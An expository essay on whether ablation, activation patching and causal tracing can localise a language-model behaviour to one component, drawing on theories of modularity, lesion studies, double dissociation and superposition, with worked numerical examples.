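# When ablation and causal tracing localise a behaviour to a single model component

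## What does it mean to say that one component is responsible for a behaviour?

A neural network is a long calculation governed by millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, and nobody writes down what each one is for. Localisation is the attempt to find which parts of a trained network produce a behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right fact or refusing a harmful request. It is a basic step in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's outputs by its internal workings. The evidence usually comes from intervening on a part. Researchers disable it and the behaviour stops, or they restore its normal activity in a disrupted run and the behaviour returns. Whether such a result justifies calling the part responsible for the behaviour depends on what counts as a part, how the researchers measure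 the behaviour, and how strong a claim they mean by "responsible".

### Components and the residual stream

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position by itself. The attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Neither block overwrites the vector it receives: it adds its output to it. The running total at a token position is the residual stream. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update that layer $l$ makes at position $i$ as

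$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, $a$ the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the MLP.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a matrix that has one column $u_w$ for each token $w$ in its vocabulary. The result is a score for every possible next token, its logit, and a function named softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Since the final stream is a sum, so is each logit. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) sets out the decomposition, which in the notation above (dropping the position index, and leaving out a normalisation step that rescales the stream) comes to

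$$\text{logit}(w) = h^{(0)} \cdot u_w + \sum_l a^{(l)} \cdot u_w + \sum_l m^{(l)} \cdot u_w$$

The first term comes from the token's initial vector. Every other term is the direct effect of one block, which is the block's own contribution to the output with later components held fixed. The attention terms split further into one term per head. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that this additive form lets researchers measure the direct contribution of every component to a predicted token.

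The terms in the formula depend on one another, so finding the largest one is not enough to show which component is responsible. A head in layer 20 computes its output from a residual stream that contains everything the first 19 layers added. An early MLP may have a direct effect near zero and still matter a great deal, because later heads use its output. Its total effect, the whole change that altering it causes in the model's output, includes the resulting changes in those heads.

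Here, a component is any part of the network that we can intervene on separately, such as an attention head or an MLP. It need not be a module in the stricter sense of a part whose elements interact more strongly with each other than with the rest of the network.

| Component | What it is | Its merits and drawbacks as a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | One adjustable number, the same for every input | The finest unit, and the most numerous |
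| Neuron | One coordinate of an activation vector, often inside an MLP | Easy to test one by one; often responds to several unrelated things |
| Attention head | One of the parallel units of an attention block | Far fewer than neurons; almost always has several functions |
| MLP or attention block | One of the two halves of a layer | Quick to search; hard to interpret |
| Layer | Both blocks, or the state of the stream after them | Everything the model computes passes through it |
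| Direction | A fixed weighted combination of neurons | Can match a single concept; there are infinitely many |
| Subspace | A set of directions | Can capture a variable that no neuron matches; finding it usually takes an optimisation procedure |

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, survey these units and describe a trade-off between them. Coarse units cover a lot and take little compute to search, but intervening on one disturbs many things at once. Fine units are more precise but harder to find. There are $2^n - 1$ possible groups of $n$ neurons, and finding directions requires a separate procedure with its own parameters, which can pick up patterns that the original model does not use.

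Directions count as possible components because of superposition. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature a direction nearly at right angles to the others. A concept that looks scattered across hundreds of neurons may therefore lie along one direction, so we can't say whether it is in one place or spread out without specifying the unit.

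### A behaviour is a score over stated inputs

GPT models reliably continue the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". To find out which component is responsible, a researcher first has to define the behaviour as a score on the model's outputs over a stated set of inputs, because "knowing where the Space Needle is" is too broad to localise. The choice of score and the choice of inputs both affect the answer.

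Which components an experiment identifies as responsible for a behaviour depends partly on the inputs it compares. Many experiments use activation patching, which replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from a run on another input. Patching finds components that carry the *difference* between the two inputs. Suppose the original prompt is "The Space Needle is located in the city of". If the second prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", only the landmark changes, and the experiment tests for components that deal with the landmark. If it is "The Space Needle is located in the country of", the experiment tests for components that determine which attribute of the landmark the model retrieves. An Italian translation of the original would pick out components that track the language. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda,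 2024) goes through the same contrasts with the Colosseum and points out what each one misses. Two prompts that ask for the countries of two political leaders will not reveal the components that make the model answer with a country, because those components do the same thing in both runs.

Which component appears responsible also depends on how the output is scored. The probability of "Seattle" can rise because a component promotes "Seattle" in particular or because it promotes city names in general. Subtracting the logit of "Paris" from the logit of "Seattle" cancels any increase common to both, but the difference also rises when a component only lowers the logit of "Paris". Probability also distorts the size of effects. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

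Accuracy, which records only whether the top answer is correct, is the score most likely to mislead someone looking for a single responsible component. Suppose four components each add 1 to the logit of "Seattle", nothing else contributes to it, and the runner-up, "Portland", has a logit of 3.5. Removing any one of the four lowers the "Seattle" logit from 4 to 3, so the answer changes to "Portland" and accuracy on that prompt falls from 100% to zero. Someone who tested just one component would conclude that it was solely responsible. The logit difference would fall by 1, from 0.5 to −0.5, and the "Seattle" logit itself would show that the component supplied a quarter of the support.

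These choices change the results. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated an earlier analysis of GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The earlier work had found two heads that push against the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda made the second prompt by swapping a name, patching flagged both heads if they measured the effect by logit difference, but only one if they measured it by probability. With the measure fixed, swapping a name flagged a different set of heads from adding random noise to the name. All the flagged heads belonged to the mechanism described in the earlier work, so the set-ups differed mainly in which part of that mechanism they revealed.

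### What "responsible" can claim

Even when the component and the behaviour are clearly defined, calling the component "responsible" can mean four different things. Readers can come to believe all four from an experiment that establishes only one. A component is *necessary* if the behaviour fails without it. It is *sufficient* if setting it alone produces the behaviour. It is *specific* to the degree that intervening on it changes the target behaviour without changing others. It is *privileged* if it meets these criteria better than other components of the same kind and size.

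Necessity is usually the easiest to show, but by itself it is weak evidence that a component is responsible for a behaviour. Unplugging the power cable from a radio that is playing jazz stops the jazz, and plugging it back in restores it. The cable is therefore necessary for the jazz and, in an otherwise working radio, even looks sufficient. But the radio needs the cable to play any station, and it needs other parts, such as the fuse, just as much. A better experiment uses two identical radios, one playing jazz and the other news. Swapping their tuner settings swaps the programmes, while swapping their cables changes nothing.

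Some components affect a network's output whatever the task, so their effect on one behaviour doesn't show that they are responsible for that behaviour in particular. In GPT-2, the MLP in the first layer has a strong effect of this kind. Zhang and Nanda found large patching effects in the first layers when they studied factual recall, and set them aside for this reason.

Interpretability inherited from the study of the brain the habit of inferring a part's function from what fails without it. According to *Theories of Brain Localization from Flourens to Lashley*, Pierre Flourens (1794–1867) was the first to show by experiment that different parts of the nervous system have different functions, and removing parts was one of his two methods. After surgeons removed part of the patient H.M.'s medial temporal lobes, mainly the hippocampus, he had severe trouble forming new memories, and researchers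 inferred that the hippocampus plays a crucial role in acquiring them. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* treats this case as the model of the lesion-deficit approach, and notes that such studies cannot rule out damage that was there before the lesion. Ablating part of a network avoids this problem, because a researcher can run the same network on the same sentence with and without the part. Other limits of lesion studies apply to ablation too. Even if damage to X is enough to impair Y, *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* cautions that damage elsewhere might impair it too, so X may be one of many necessary parts. And if the impairment lasts only until surviving circuits adapt, it is unclear whether to call the lost region necessary at all, a question that *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* raises about patients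 who recover.

Heimersheim and Nanda use two miniature circuits to show that neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. In the first, component C responds only when A and B are both on. Disrupting A in a working run makes the behaviour fail, so A is necessary. Restoring A alone in a run where both are disrupted does not bring the behaviour back, because B is still off, so A is not sufficient. In the second circuit, C responds when either A or B is on. Restoring A alone now brings the behaviour back, so A is sufficient, but it is not necessary because the behaviour survives disrupting A alone while B remains on.

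Both verdicts depend on the state of the rest of the network. In the first circuit, restoring A would bring the behaviour back if the disruption had spared B. *PatchLens* (2026) includes this condition in its definition, calling an activation sufficient "in the target context" when patching it in moves the output towards the other prompt's answer. The target context is the state that the target prompt gives the rest of the network.

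Even showing that a component is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour can be uninformative. Everything the model computes passes through each layer, so replacing a layer's whole output at every token position with its output on another prompt has exactly the same effect as running the model on that other prompt. By this test, every layer is necessary and sufficient for every behaviour that distinguishes the two prompts. A claim that one component is responsible must therefore also rest on specificity and privilege.

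Testing whether a component is specific to a behaviour requires a second score, for the effect on other behaviours. Someone who disables a head and finds that the model no longer answers "Seattle" should also check whether it still places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, still gives the Space Needle's country, and still writes grammatical English. The right checks depend on the claim, since disabling a head said to handle landmarks in general should affect the Eiffel Tower answer too. Mueller and colleagues call this property selectivity, list it among their criteria for a good causal explanation, and observe that researchers seldom measure it. They say it still needs checking when a small set of components reproduces the behaviour, although researchers commonly assume that such a set is selective.

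Calling a component *the* one responsible for a behaviour implies that it is privileged over other components. Testing this requires applying the same intervention and the same score to other components of equal size. The claim can be true at one scale and false at another. Meng and colleagues attribute the recall of facts to MLPs in the middle layers, as the model processes the last token of the subject's name. This privileges MLPs over attention at that position, and middle layers over other layers. But they also conjecture that any one of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. If so, the band of middle layers is privileged, but no single layer within it is.

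### Reading out, intervening and editing

Claims about *where* a network stores a piece of knowledge are also ambiguous, because "where" has three meanings. Localisation is representational if one can read the information out of a component, for instance by training a small classifier (a probe) to predict the city from the component's activations. It is causal if intervening on those activations changes the behaviour. It is editable if changing the component's weights changes the behaviour, preferably for paraphrases of the prompt too and without affecting unrelated facts.

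Good evidence for one of these may not support the others. A radio's display shows which station is on, but the music keeps playing if the display is covered. Similarly, a probe can find information that the model never uses, or detect a different property that correlates with the one of interest. Mueller and colleagues report that early probing studies often made claims without testing them by intervention. The reverse inference also fails. As with the power cable, intervening on a component can change the answer even when that component holds no information about which answer is right.

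The gap between causal and editable localisation is easier to overlook, since both involve changing something inside the model and watching the output. The first changes activations, which are computed anew for each input, and the second changes weights, which stay the same across inputs. An activation copied from an undisturbed run already depends on all the earlier layers. Patching it into a disturbed run may therefore restore "Seattle" because information about the answer passes through that component, even if the component's weights store no information about the Space Needle.

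An edit can mislead in the other direction. Meng and colleagues developed a method that rewrites the weights of a single MLP so that the model gives Paris as the Space Needle's location. An optimisation procedure first searches for an output vector that makes the model predict "Paris", and the edit then makes the MLP produce that vector whenever the prompt mentions the Space Needle. A successful edit shows that a new vector at that point can override whatever used to produce "Seattle", but not whether "Seattle" originally came from that MLP.

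## What is a module, and why is modularity a matter of degree?

Ablation, patching and editing disturb one component and measure the effect on the whole network's output. How much we can learn about that component from the result depends on how strongly it interacts with the rest of the network. "Module" usually means a part that interacts little with its surroundings, but researchers disagree about what else a part needs to count as one. Colombo (2013), in *Moving forward and beyond the modularity debate*, gives this disagreement as one of the two main reasons people who argue about whether the mind is modular so often talk past each other.

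### Weak interactions between parts

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon observed that many complex systems consist of subsystems whose parts interact more strongly with each other than with parts elsewhere. He called such a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between subsystems are "weak, but not negligible". Each subsystem then behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and over a long period depends on them only in aggregate, through something like their average state.

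Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated rooms, and flimsy partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, a few hours later cubicles in the same room will be at nearly the same temperature, while the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days the whole building is at one temperature. Between those two times, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building's temperatures.

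A smaller version, with invented figures, can show how the description breaks down. Put four rooms in a row, with a thin wall between rooms 1 and 2, a thick wall between 2 and 3, and a thin wall between 3 and 4. At every step, rooms on either side of a thin wall exchange 0.4 of their temperature difference, and rooms 2 and 3 exchange a fraction $c$ of theirs. Room 2, for instance, changes according to

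$$T_2' = T_2 + 0.4\,(T_1 - T_2) + c\,(T_3 - T_2)$$

In the first run, $c = 0.01$, room 1 starts at 20 degrees, and the others start at zero. After one step, room 1 is at 12 degrees and room 2 is at 8. After three steps, rooms 1 and 2 are almost equal, and rooms 3 and 4 have barely changed. The second run starts from the same temperatures but has a thinner middle wall, so $c = 0.3$. The table gives the temperatures of rooms 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order.

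| Step | Thick middle wall ($c = 0.01$) | Thin middle wall ($c = 0.3$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20, 0, 0, 0 | 20, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 10.0, 9.8, 0.1, 0.0 | 9.1, 7.0, 2.9, 1.0 |
| 10 | 9.6, 9.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 5.9, 5.4, 4.6, 4.1 |
| 100 | 6.9, 6.9, 3.1, 3.1 | 5.0, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 |

Someone who ignored rooms 3 and 4 would predict 10.0 degrees for room 1 at step 10. The true figure is 9.6 with the thick wall and 5.9 with the thin one, so the prediction is nearly right only with the thick wall. One thermometer per pair is also no longer enough with the thin wall, because the temperature gap across it at step 10 is only twice the gap inside a pair, compared with about 80 times for the thick wall. The pairs don't stop being modules at any particular value of $c$ between 0.01 and 0.3. Predictions that treat them separately get gradually worse as the wall gets thinner, and how much error is acceptable depends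 on what the prediction is for.

Modularity also depends on how long we wait. Even through the thick wall, 4% of the heat has reached the other pair by step 10 and 31% by step 100. A deep network has the same problem, with layers in place of steps. A change made in an early layer passes through many others before it reaches the output, so small side effects can accumulate.

Simon argued that nearly decomposable systems should be common. He imagined two watchmakers who each build watches of 1,000 parts and often have to stop to answer the phone. One makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, so he loses little work when interrupted. The other's unfinished watch falls apart each time, and Simon estimated that he needs about four thousand times as long per watch. By this argument, evolution favours systems built from stable pieces. The argument gives much less reason to expect modules in a neural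 network, because training usually adjusts all the weights together instead of assembling the network from parts.

### Changing one part and leaving the rest alone

The psychologist Saul Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, instead defines modules by intervention. Two parts of a mental process are modules if and only if each can be changed without changing the other. To show this, an experimenter needs two manipulations, each of which changes a different part and leaves the other unchanged.

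*Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules* (Sternberg, 2003) describes a reaction-time experiment by Smulders and colleagues that follows this design. People saw a digit that indicated which hand to respond with. The researchers recorded when motor cortex activity began to favour one hand, and used that moment to split the reaction time into an earlier and a later interval. Changing the visual quality of the digit changed the earlier interval by 34 milliseconds and the later one by 1 millisecond. Asking for three keystrokes instead of one changed the later interval by 21 milliseconds and the earlier one by 4 milliseconds. This looks like two modules, one for interpreting the digit and one for starting the response.

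Strictly, though, the definition requires the small effects to be zero, and each of those estimates had a standard error of 8 milliseconds. Sternberg warns that failing to find an effect may only mean the data are noisy, so anyone who claims a part stayed the same should say how large a change the experiment could have missed. He also asks whether a weaker criterion might be more useful, one that allows each manipulation to affect both parts as long as it affects one of them more.

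Brain imaging results give a reason to prefer the weaker criterion. Pinel and colleagues had people judge whether a number was above or below 65, and varied both the notation (digits or words) and the number's distance from 65. Nine brain regions responded to notation. If distance affected a separate module, it should have had no effect in any of these regions. When Sternberg reanalysed the data, distance changed the effect of notation in two of the nine regions and had its own effect in a third. He calls it an important unresolved issue that some regions fit the prediction and others don't.

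Philosophers of causation have a similar definition. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, defend the view that we can use causes to manipulate their effects. On their account, a system's causal relations correspond to distinct mechanisms, and it is possible to disrupt one without disturbing the others. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, applies this to the parts of a mechanism, requiring that we can in principle change one part's behaviour independently of the rest. The full condition, which *Woodward on mechanisms* (2011) reproduces, concerns the rule each part follows, not the values it happens to take.

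This distinction matters for ablation. Suppose one attention head computes $a = f(x)$ from the input and a later head computes $b = g(a)$. Ablating the earlier head replaces $a = f(x)$ with $a = 0$, which changes the value of $b$ but not the rule $g$.

A trained network meets the causal condition almost automatically. Overwriting one head's output changes none of the weights, so every other head still computes the same function of its inputs. This holds even if the heads interact so strongly that no division of the network would produce modules in Simon's sense. Being able to ablate a head cleanly is therefore not evidence that the head is such a module.

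In *Modularity*, Cartwright denies that causal systems have to be modular even in the causal sense, and names Hausman and Woodward among those she opposes. A neural network could fail this condition if one neuron contributes to two features, because changing the neuron's incoming weights changes its contribution to both. The neuron is a cause of both features, but at that point the two causal relations have no separate mechanisms to disrupt. In the later *Mechanistic Explanation*, Woodward also finds it plausible that many biological systems do not suit explanations of this kind.

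### Does a module need its own location?

The account that comes closest to requiring a location is also the best known in psychology. Fodor (1983), in *Modularity of Mind*, lists five questions to ask about a mental system:

- Does it deal with only one kind of subject matter?
- Is it innate?
- Is it a basic unit, or assembled from simpler processes?
- Does it run on its own localised brain structure?
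- Does it have its own memory and attention, or share them with other systems?

In *The Modularity of Mind*, Jerry Fodor describes modular systems as roughly those that are specialised, innate, basic, localised and self-sufficient. He later adds informational encapsulation, meaning that the system cannot use what the rest of the mind knows. For example, two lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after you have measured them and found them equal.

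Fodor says that each of his questions about modularity has a "more or less" answer, and that by modular he always means modular "to some interesting extent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* counts nine marks in his full list and reads him as requiring most of them, with encapsulation the most important. A distinct location is only one of these marks, so a system could have it only slightly and still count as modular. Innateness, another mark, fits neural networks badly because their weights come from training. Sternberg sets Fodor's concept aside as narrower than his own.

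Simon treats location as a clue to modularity, not as part of its definition. Biologists find the structures inside a cell by looking, but social groups can be identified only by who talks to whom. In most physical and biological systems, grouping parts by location gives the same result as grouping them by interaction, because things that interact strongly tend to be close together. He names nerve cells and telephone wires as exceptions, since they allow strong and specific interactions over long distances. The residual stream of a transformer is another exception, so attention heads that work together need not be in neighbouring layers.

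Sternberg distinguishes a process, which takes place over time, from a processor, which is a part of the machine. A modular process need not have a brain region to itself, and a specialised region does not guarantee a modular process. Suppose that a region supplies attention to the other processes that a certain class of tasks requires. It is active only in those tasks, so it looks specialised. But any change in it alters the processes that depend on it, so they are not separately modifiable. Like the radio's power cable, the region is necessary for the tasks but does not perform them. Henson (2011), replying to a later article by Sternberg, argues that brain imaging is likely to reveal mental modules better than reaction times do, but only to the extent that separate processors imply separate processes.

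In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) count anything that serves a specific function in a neural network as a functionally relevant part, including a circuit or a representation spread over many neurons. On this view, a module might consist of six heads in four different layers, or a direction to which hundreds of neurons contribute. A behaviour can therefore belong to a module without belonging to a single component, so the claim that it belongs to head 7 of layer 12, for example, needs separate evidence.

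### Scoring modularity from the wiring

Network science, which studies systems as nodes joined by edges, has a standard score for how well a network divides into groups. The physicist Mark Newman's $Q$ compares the share of edges that fall inside groups with the share we would expect if the edges were placed at random and each node kept its number of edges:

$$Q = \sum_g \left[ \frac{L_g}{m} - \left(\frac{d_g}{2m}\right)^2 \right]$$

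Here $m$ is the number of edges in the network, $L_g$ is the number of edges inside group $g$, and $d_g$ is the number of edge-ends attached to the nodes of $g$.

Two triangles joined by a single edge have seven edges in total, so $m = 7$. If we treat each triangle as a group, each group has three edges inside it and seven edge-ends, six from its own edges and one from the joining edge. Each therefore contributes $3/7 - (7/14)^2 \approx 0.179$, and $Q$ is about 0.36. If we join the other two pairs of corners as well, $Q$ falls to 0.17. If we join every node to every other, it falls to −0.1, and the triangles are no longer groups in any useful sense. The score also depends on where we draw the boundaries. With the single joining edge, moving one of its endpoints into the other group brings $Q$ down to 0.12. Researchers usually search for the division with the highest score.

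The formula also works for edges of different strengths, with sums of strengths in place of counts. For the four rooms, divided into pairs, $Q$ is 0.49 with the thick wall, close to the maximum of 0.5 for two groups, and 0.23 with the thin one. The thin-wall score is still well above zero, even though treating the pairs as separate gave an error of four degrees for room 1 by step 10. $Q$ measures whether connections within the groups are stronger than expected by chance, not how much error comes from ignoring the connections between them.

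The score also doesn't measure what the groups do. The two triangles would score 0.36 whether one handled landmarks and the other handled grammar, or each did half of both. A strong edge may also carry nothing on the inputs a researcher cares about, because the unit at its start is never active on them. In a transformer, it isn't even clear which edges to draw, because the residual stream connects almost every component to almost everything after it. How much passes along those connections depends on the weights and the input, so it can differ completely between two networks with the same architecture.

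### When localisation should fail

Scientists usually have to start studying a system without knowing how modular it is. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993) examines how biologists do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* calls the book the earliest clear statement of the "new mechanism", a school in philosophy that explains what a system does by its parts and their organisation. Biologists first break the system's activity down into simpler operations (decomposition), then assign each operation to a part (localisation). Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, recommends the same two steps for neural networks. Both steps are heuristics, or rules of thumb, and can lead to the wrong answer.

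Bechtel and Richardson place systems on a scale from component systems to integrated systems. In a component system, what a part does depends mostly on the part itself. In an integrated system, the parts continually affect each other, for instance through feedback, so what one part does depends on what the others are doing. Localisation assumes that the system is near the component end.

The history of fermentation shows how the assumption can be wrong and still useful. In 1897 Eduard Buchner found that juice pressed from yeast turns sugar into alcohol without living cells. He attributed this to a single enzyme, which he named zymase. He was wrong that one enzyme was responsible, but by looking for zymase, later biochemists found about a dozen enzymes in the juice, each working on the product of another, along with smaller molecules that they all depend on.

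A small model shows why interactions cause the trouble. Let a behaviour's score $y$ depend on two components, where $x_i$ is 1 if component $i$ is working and 0 if it has been ablated:

$$y = 3x_1 + x_2 + b\,x_1x_2$$

The number $b$ measures how strongly the two components interact. If $b = 0.2$, the intact system scores 4.2. Ablating component 1 lowers the score by 3.2, and turning it back on when both components are off raises the score by 3. The two results nearly agree, and by either measure component 1 supplies about three quarters of the behaviour.

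If $b = 4$, the intact system scores 8. Ablating component 1 now costs 7, or 88% of the behaviour, but restoring it alone brings back only 3, or 38%. Ablating component 2 costs 5. The two losses add up to 12, more than the whole behaviour, so they cannot be shares of it. Each experiment gives a correct measurement, but of component 1 together with a particular state of component 2. (If $b$ is negative, the components duplicate each other's work, and ablating either one may change very little.)

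The central prediction is therefore that interventions on single components should succeed to the extent that interactions between parts are weak, and should fail in integrated systems. Ablating a component in an integrated system can still have an effect, but the size of that effect depends on what the other components are doing, so the experiment does not support a claim about that component alone.

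The component also has to match the module. If five heads form a module, ablating one of them intervenes inside the module, where interactions are strong. Single-head ablation could therefore give confusing results even in a network that divides perfectly into modules.

Simon suspected that complex systems without a hierarchy of parts may largely escape our observation and understanding. Fodor took a similar view of the mind, writing that modular systems may be the only ones we have any serious hope of understanding. If they are right, the behaviours researchers have explained are a biased sample, and we can infer little from a list of successful localisations about how many behaviours are localised.

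### A decisive part in a system that is not modular

One objection to the prediction is that a single part can be decisive for one behaviour even when the system is highly integrated. Human metabolism is a dense web of reactions, yet nearly all cases of the disease phenylketonuria come from the failure of one liver enzyme, which breaks down the amino acid phenylalanine. Researchers established this without having to show that metabolism was modular.

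The objection is right about individual cases, because $Q$ and near-decomposability describe a whole system, while a behaviour may use only a small part of it. The experiment depends on how strongly the component interacts with the rest of the system *in producing that behaviour, on those inputs*. These interactions can be weak even if there are many strong ones elsewhere. Conversely, even in a very modular network, naming the city of the Space Needle might require one module to recognise the landmark, another to retrieve its location and a third to select a city instead of a country, so no single module would be responsible for the answer.

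A part can also be decisive because so much passes through it. In the two joined triangles, removing either endpoint of the joining edge disconnects the groups and stops every behaviour that needs both. The effect would be large and reliable, but not specific to any of those behaviours. Phenylketonuria is partly like this, because the phenylalanine that builds up harms the brain, far from the liver.

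Across many behaviours, single components should be responsible more often in networks whose parts interact weakly. But we can't use this prediction to determine whether a particular behaviour has a location.

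## How modular are trained neural networks?

Near-decomposability and Newman's $Q$ describe how strongly parts interact, but not which functions each part serves. To find out whether two functions rely on separate parts, researchers usually borrow a test from the study of brain damage.

### Double dissociation and Plaut's objection

In a double dissociation, damage to one part of a system impairs function A and spares B, while damage to another part does the reverse. For example, one patient with a brain injury can read but no longer recognises faces, and another recognises faces but cannot read. The first patient's injury may have destroyed a region that deals with faces, but recognising faces may also be more demanding than reading, so that damage almost anywhere would affect it first. The second patient makes that alternative much less likely. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural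 networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call double dissociation the gold standard for establishing modularity in neuroscience. Testing for it in a neural network requires ablating two parts separately and scoring both functions after each ablation.

David Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) shows that double dissociation can mislead as a test for modules. Plaut damaged a connectionist network (a neural network built as a model of the mind) that pronounces written words by way of their meaning. Its direct pathway turns the letters into a rough version of the meaning, and its clean-up pathway pulls that version towards the nearest exact meaning. Damage to the direct pathway impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete words, and severe damage to the clean-up pathway did the reverse. The network uses both pathways for every word, even though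 these results suggest a separate module for each kind. Concrete words have more features of meaning, so the clean-up pathway can repair more of the errors in their rough versions. Abstract words get less of this help and depend more on the direct pathway.

Two shared pathways can produce a perfect double dissociation, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the network pronounces a word correctly if the total support for that word is at least 0.5.

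| | Support for concrete words | Support for abstract words |
|---|---|---|
| Both pathways working | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Direct pathway ablated | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Clean-up pathway ablated | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Ablating the direct pathway lowers accuracy on abstract words from 100% to zero and leaves accuracy on concrete words at 100%. Ablating the clean-up pathway has exactly the opposite effect. But the direct pathway also supplies 40% of the support for concrete words, which the accuracy scores don't reflect.

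Martin Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, replies that the step from a double dissociation to separate modules has always been an inference to the best explanation. Plaut's network adds a rival explanation for researchers to weigh, but a double dissociation is still evidence for separate modules. Bullinaria and Chater (1995), in *Connectionist Modelling*, questioned whether larger networks without modules show double dissociations. In their simulations, small networks sometimes did because a few units mattered a great deal, whereas damage to larger ones consistently affected the same kind of item first. This objection applies better to results from random damage to a uniform network than to Plaut's results, because his two lesions damaged pathways that do different things.

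The double dissociation in Plaut's network correctly indicates that the two pathways differ, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they differ in the kind of word they handle. A double dissociation is therefore good evidence that two parts contribute differently to two functions, but weaker evidence about what each part does.

### Superposition, and why single neurons look unspecialised

The result of the test also depends on which parts we damage, and single neurons are often a poor choice. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, review two of the main explanations. One is that the architecture may not push features to align with individual neurons, so a network can spread two features over the same two neurons as easily as it can give each its own. The other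 is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so each feature cannot have its own neuron.

A layer of two neurons can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Neuron 1 is active for all three features, so it looks unspecialised, and ablating it disturbs all three. Later layers can still tell the features apart by taking the dot product of the layer's activations with each feature's direction and treating negative results as zero. If only feature 1 is on, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0. If features 1 and 2 are both on, their dot products are each 0.5 instead of 1, so the arrangement works well only when few features are on at once.

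Superposition makes it impossible to separate features perfectly, even for someone who knows all their directions. Ablating the direction of feature 1 lowers the reading of feature 2 from 1 to 0.75. No change of axes can prevent this interference for all three features, because a plane has only two independent directions. The interference is smaller in larger layers, because random directions are closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, ablating one random direction typically removes about a thousandth of another.

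When features do not align with individual neurons but also do not outnumber them, a change of axes can separate the features completely. A network could then be modular even though none of its neurons is specialised.

### Modules that no single neuron reveals

Saha and colleagues test for this by defining three levels of modularity. Each level allows more ways of redrawing the axes of activation space than the one before. The table shows what the levels mean for two neurons that carry two independent quantities, $p$ and $q$.

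| Level | Allowed change of axes | Neurons that first pass at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Sorting neurons into groups | $p$ and $q$ |
| Orthogonal | Any rotation | $p + q$ and $p - q$ |
| Linear | Any reversible linear map, within a limit on stretching | $p + q$ and $q$ |

In the orthogonal example, zeroing either neuron damages both quantities, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one axis for $p$ and another for $q$. In the linear example, the directions of $p$ and $q$ are only 45 degrees apart, so no rotation can separate them. Deleting everything along the direction of $p$ also deletes part of $q$. To remove $p$ without changing $q$, we have to replace the first neuron's value with the second's, which leaves $q$ in both.

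To find the axes in a real network, Saha and colleagues multiply its vector of activations $h$ by a matrix $Q$ (unrelated to Newman's score) and divide the result into three blocks:

$$Qh = [z_A,\ z_B,\ z_{\text{res}}]$$

They train $Q$ so that a simple linear readout can perform task A from $z_A$ and task B from $z_B$. The residual block, $z_{\text{res}}$, holds everything else. They then run the network on new trials, and at every time step they set $z_A$ or $z_B$ to zero, convert the result back with $Q^{-1}$, and let the network continue. They score the outcome with a double dissociation index:

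$$\text{DDI} = \max[0,\ \min(s_A, s_B) - \max(c_A, c_B)]$$

When the ablation targets task A, $s_A$ is the drop in accuracy on task A and $c_A$ is the drop on task B. When it targets task B, $s_B$ is the drop on task B and $c_B$ is the drop on task A. The index is the smaller of $s_A$ and $s_B$ minus the larger of $c_A$ and $c_B$, or zero if that difference is negative. It is therefore high only if each ablation reduces accuracy much more on its target task than on the other task.

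The main experiment uses recurrent networks, which process an input over many time steps and feed their own activations back in at each one. Each network has 256 neurons and performs 11 tasks with over 95% accuracy. Two of these tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli, require no computation in common. Each network uses either softplus or tanh to convert a neuron's input into its output. Softplus outputs are never negative and can grow without limit, while tanh outputs level off at −1 and 1.

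| How they chose the two parts | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons grouped by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Neurons grouped by a learned permutation | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

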